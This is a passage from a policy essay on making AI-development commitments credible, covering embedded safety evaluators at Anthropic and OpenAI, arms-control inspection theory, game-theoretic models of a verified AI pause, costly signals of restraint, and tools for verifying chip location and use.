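The public could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected the support for them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but such redactions limit how far evaluators can reassure a competitor, who has to accept their verdict largely on trust.

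OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about internal-only models, from which a rival would learn the most about a hidden lead. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the work, and Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

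Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work.

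Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak is in a dispute with the company, so his account should be treated with some caution, but the published terms support his main point. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

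Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and adds that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. OpenAI likewise decides whether to continue after its pilots end.

Evaluators may not deter a developer that can dismiss them. Suppose a developer would gain 20 by secretly breaking a promise and lose 50 if caught. If the chance of discovery is 20%, its expected loss is only 10, so it breaks the promise. Evaluators who raise the chance to 80% raise the expected loss to 40, so it keeps the promise. But if it can first dismiss the evaluators and lose only 5 in reputation, its total expected loss falls to 15, and it again gains by breaking the promise. To prevent this, the loss from dismissing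 them must exceed 10. If AGI raised the gain from breaking the promise to 60, the developer would break it even with the evaluators in place.

Publicly dismissing its evaluators would probably hurt either company today, because journalists and legislators would notice. Letting a pilot expire or narrowing the next one would attract less attention. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work, which makes quiet narrowing easier to detect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. If a law required access, the companies could no longer decide to remove evaluators, though a later government could repeal the law.

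Delay is another weakness, since restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on quick detection. A four-month assessment followed by a review for redactions could take longer than the lead it was supposed to reveal lasts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Time to make fixes is sensible for a security flaw, but it would help a developer that was breaking an agreement on pace. Evaluators could avoid some of this delay by issuing frequent short statements on whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit, without publishing the evidence.

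For now, neither company has given its evaluators such a limit to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. If an evaluator at Anthropic reported that the risks had become severe, the February policy would require the company to delay only if its leaders agreed and also believed that the company was ahead.

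## Studies of how to make AI commitments hold

An evaluator who sees enough of a laboratory to reassure its rivals also sees things those rivals would like to know. States face the same problem when they try to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle much like Fearon's. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome that arming would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. But a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

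### Why inspection is hard to accept

They answer that inspectors may also find a state's weak points, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, and so make attacking it more attractive. An agreement therefore needs inspections that catch cheating often enough to deter it, but don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose A inspects B. The agreement is worth 0.55 to A, and a conflict without inspections would be worth 0.45. B gains 0.1 by cheating undetected and loses 0.1 if caught, so B complies only if inspections catch at least half of all cheating. Suppose also that perfect inspections would add 0.15 to what A could get from a conflict, and weaker ones proportionately less. A then keeps the agreement as long as inspections catch no more than two thirds of cheating, so any detection rate between a half and two thirds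 works. If perfect inspections would add 0.25 instead, A breaks the agreement when inspections catch more than 40% of cheating. No detection rate works in that case, because B complies only if they catch at least half.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without this exposure, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. So in their theory, hidden arming prevents an agreement only because the inspecting side has its own commitment problem, which is that it can't promise to ignore what it learns.

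In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Governments that want to keep arming can use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections, so their stated fears are not always good evidence. Iraq's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it had little to hide and suffered badly for obstructing inspectors.

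The theory suggests that a limit on the number of very large AI data centres would be much easier to agree on than a limit on what happens inside them. Rivals can count data centres mostly from outside, but checking what happens inside would require inspectors to enter buildings that may also hold model weights, customers' data and military projects. Private ownership helps somewhat, because a company's data centre probably contains fewer state secrets than an army base, but this advantage shrinks as armed forces come to depend on the same models and buildings.

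### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's civilian uses affect whether its military uses can be controlled. In their later essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military forms look alike, and both are so embedded in other systems that inspectors would learn too much about those systems. Nuclear inspections are less threatening because a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

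Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep AI-enabled weapons recognisably different from civilian products, rather than try to limit AI itself. Members might mark military systems with cryptographic watermarks, run those systems on special chips or isolated networks, and submit to audits. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. States have created such differences through policy before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote, hardened silos and kept the space rockets above ground.

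The essay describes commercial reasons for companies to join the cartel. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products, and a company outside the cartel might lose access to markets. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel would do little about the commitment problem, though, because it would not slow anyone's progress towards AGI. Vaynman and Volpe also say that it could work only if the first state to reach AGI gained no massive advantage with which to eliminate its adversaries, and if the rules did not expose companies' private information. The first condition rules out the situation in which a preventive attack is most tempting. Watermarks also identify only the systems of states that comply. A state that wants to hide a weapon can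 leave the watermark out, and inspectors would again have to distinguish the weapon from a civilian product.

They may also give up on controlling AI too early. They argue that no single state could impose rules, partly because AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories. That is a fair description of AI models, but chips do have such choke points. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

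### How long a verified pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement under which two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

Both countries first pay for monitoring, and then each decides whether to keep the pause or secretly resume. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both resume. If one resumes and the other doesn't respond, the country that resumed gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

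These payoffs are based on survival being worth 1 to each country and control of the future being worth a total of 4, which they split equally unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

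A country that cheats expects 1.0 if it is exposed in time and 3.2 if it is not, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely exposure reaches about 32%. Suppose monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month, and exposure is useful only within a response window of *w* months from the start of the cheating. The chance of timely exposure is then 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a mutual pause gives each only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 6.89 months for monitoring to deter cheating without outweighing the gain from cooperation. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

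At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped. This is twice the follower's original lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from the spread of the leader's methods, and that spread slows as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner, although the visible gap in capability hasn't changed.

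| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Since racing is worth 1.0, both countries would still pay for monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24, and the limit is month 18.9. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering that the other had cheated, the limit would fall to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8, when the calculation ends because the rest of the planned 36-month pause is too short for the follower to catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the countries also verified that the follower matched the leader's safety research,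 the pause would become safer and more valuable, and the limit would move to month 25.5. An agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the limit, but Gan assumes that compute keeps growing.

This standard of deterrence is low, since a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on at least an even chance of catching a cheat would need *m* to be 0.058 on the first day, which is already more than either country would pay. Such a government might reject a pause even though keeping it would be in its rival's interest.

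Gan chose most of the inputs that determine these dates. No evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost, the chances of catastrophe and the 12-month window for cheating by the leader are also assumptions. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a published scenario. A race is much more dangerous in that scenario, so at first the victim would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably end in disaster. The victim's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

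The model also counts a country as losing its position once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheated from the beginning would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Gan also assumes that the follower's research progresses as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Epoch AI's count, China has received about 14% as much new AI compute as the United States since 2022. In Gan's model, where quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, 14% of the compute gives about 37% of the leader's research capacity. In the closest cases Gan calculates, the limits on the pause are 8.0 and 2.5 months. National totals are only a rough guide to what one secret project could use, but on these figures 18.9 months looks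 optimistic for the United States and China. The model's monitoring cost also leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets, which worries Coe and Vaynman, and including it would shorten the pause further.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds in every variant Gan tries that has a window. It means that negotiators can't use the size of the leader's lead to judge how long an agreement will last.

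### Promising not to dominate

A leader that will not pause could instead try to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state bears the cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect on a state that wants to dominate |
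|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Restrains it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | None once it has the advantage |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running a base abroad | None once it has the advantage |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets held in escrow | Restrains it if the refund exceeds the gain |

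In their appendix, they work through a game for each kind. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but state B does not. A chooses a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 2 in a war, B would lose 8 if A dominated it, and domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

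Sunk costs do not reassure B in this game, because an aggressive A would accept larger ones than a restrained A. A restrained A would give up at most 2 to prevent an attack, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 12, because it also expects to gain 10 later. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work if A would lose at least 10 by using its advantage. Even an aggressive A would then leave the advantage unused, so B can stay at peace without knowing whether A is aggressive. Tying hands would reveal A's type only if an aggressive A preferred fighting now to holding an advantage it could not use.

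Such a large penalty is hard to arrange because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. As Delaney also points out, a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the usual penalties. And sums that look enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

Changes of government are a separate problem, since a restrained president may have an aggressive successor. In the game, B would lose 2 from war and 8 from being dominated, so it attacks if it thinks A is more than 25% likely to try to dominate it. If B would lose 40 from being dominated, the threshold falls to 5%. The appendix applies this calculation to tying hands, but a penalty of 10 for trying to dominate B would restrain any leader who valued domination at 10 or less. The greater danger for tying hands is a new leader who values domination more or finds a way to cancel the penalty.

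Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. This suggests that rivals shouldn't always wait for political calm before negotiating, although a later government could still abandon the agreement.

Because B attacks only above a threshold, A may not need to reassure B completely. Suppose B thinks it 50% likely that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, 60% likely that A would then get it first, and 70% likely that A would use it. The combined chance is 21%, just below the threshold of 25%. In a case like this, modest evidence of restraint could keep B below the threshold. It would help much less if B feared a loss of 40.

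Patell and Guest also discuss guarantees that would remove a country's option to dominate others. The country might build only AI systems that refuse to help with a first strike, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a guarantee would not depend on anyone's intentions, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that the country had no secret unrestricted systems. Even a restricted model might speed up research that led to new weapons or to an unrestricted successor. So a large enough power shift could make the guarantee obsolete, and a new government could replace the restricted systems with unrestricted ones.

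Their nearer-term suggestions include stronger congressional control over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. A law's definitions could limit that congressional control. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, for example, defined a significant conflict partly as one lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over by then. Some signals could also backfire. For instance, a new rule for secret AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

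### What the checking tools can do

Verifying a pause requires counting chips, finding them and checking what they are computing. Tools for the last task are the least advanced.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, and a government with spies and legal powers could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China could fill 66 sites of that size. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous systems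 come to need less compute. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal or political resistance.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. On-site inspection is the only location check it rates as both established and highly effective. But American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers.

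A less intrusive method measures how quickly a chip answers trusted servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as potentially very effective but novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The H100 already has features that could support it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The method can't track chips during shipping and storage, when they are switched off.

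Methods for checking what chips compute are much less mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Inspectors could then rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. Tapping the connections between servers looks more practical than tapping individual chips, which would be very difficult.

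An operator could also account for all its compute. If the verified jobs add up to everything its chips could have done, no capacity is left for a secret training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this accounting to prove that it had not trained a model above an agreed size. But even an honest operator's totals may not match. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> because chips repeat some steps to save memory. An inspector would have to decide whether the undeclared third was used for repeated steps or for something forbidden.

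| Tool | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips and serial numbers | In use for export controls | Intrusive, and smugglers can stage a visit |
| Satellite images and company records | In use by researchers | Small sites are hard to find |
| Timing a chip's replies | Feasible within about a year, not yet used for export enforcement | Cannot follow chips that are switched off |
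| Recording traffic and rerunning work | Designs and partial methods | Covers only declared chips |
| Meters built into or around chips | No working prototypes | Years of development, and both sides must trust the hardware |
| Chips held in escrow | A proposal | The owner may retake them or stop needing them |

Some of these designs could ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identify. A device that reported only whether a data centre had kept to the rules would reveal far less than a visiting engineer could learn, or than the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already see. But each side would distrust a device the other had built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a design meant to avoid this difficulty by recording a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust, though the design does not cover undeclared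 compute.

That gap matters most for limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so checks on chip use give high confidence only if they cover nearly every relevant cluster. A developer might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work. These tools therefore suit an agreement on very large training runs better than one on algorithms or small experiments.

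Escrow would go beyond checking for violations by penalising them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave them there indefinitely because it could still use them, whereas money held in escrow has to be returned eventually and then no longer restrains anyone. But a dominant United States might retake the chips by force, or have so many others that it could do without them. The host would also become a target, as the Gulf states that housed Amazon's data centres did.

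The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for making such a penalty automatic. Under it, a complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful state to block, but a false alarm could trigger it.

### The race to commit first

Methods that make promises binding can also make threats binding. In the first example of bargaining over compute, both sides preferred a deal to war if A's share was between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose each side can irrevocably commit to fight unless it gets its demand. If A commits first to demanding 0.79, B does best to accept 0.21. If B commits first to demanding 0.39, A does best to accept 0.61. If both make these commitments before seeing the other's, their demands add up to 1.18, more than the total available, and the two sides fight.

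Suppose the two sides would agree on 0.7 and 0.3 if neither committed. A side that commits gains 0.09 if its rival hasn't, and loses only 0.01 if its rival has, because giving in to an extreme demand is barely better than fighting. So it should commit unless it thinks its rival is more than 90% likely to have done so. In the equilibrium where both sides are equally likely to commit, each commits 90% of the time and they fight 81% of the time. More moderate demands, of 0.75 and 0.35, would reduce the chance of war to 25%. In both cases, the ability to commit creates a risk of war between two sides that could otherwise have reached a deal.

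Patell and Guest warn that if America can make binding commitments about AI, adversaries could coerce it into ones it should refuse. They suggest focusing on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. General-purpose tools would be difficult to limit to such demands. If a host country could destroy American chips after an invasion, for example, it could also threaten to destroy them over a trade dispute.

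The power to threaten can sometimes prevent an attack. In the two-year example, the declining side would have had no need to attack if it could have bound itself to fight for a decent share the following year. The danger comes mainly from commitments that one side makes blindly and cannot revise. The conditional programs that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would avoid some of this danger, because each program reads the other before deciding what to do. But a side already committed to an extreme demand could refuse to take part. Chip counts and location checks carry less of this risk, because they help rivals verify a limit both have accepted but do little to make a threat automatic.
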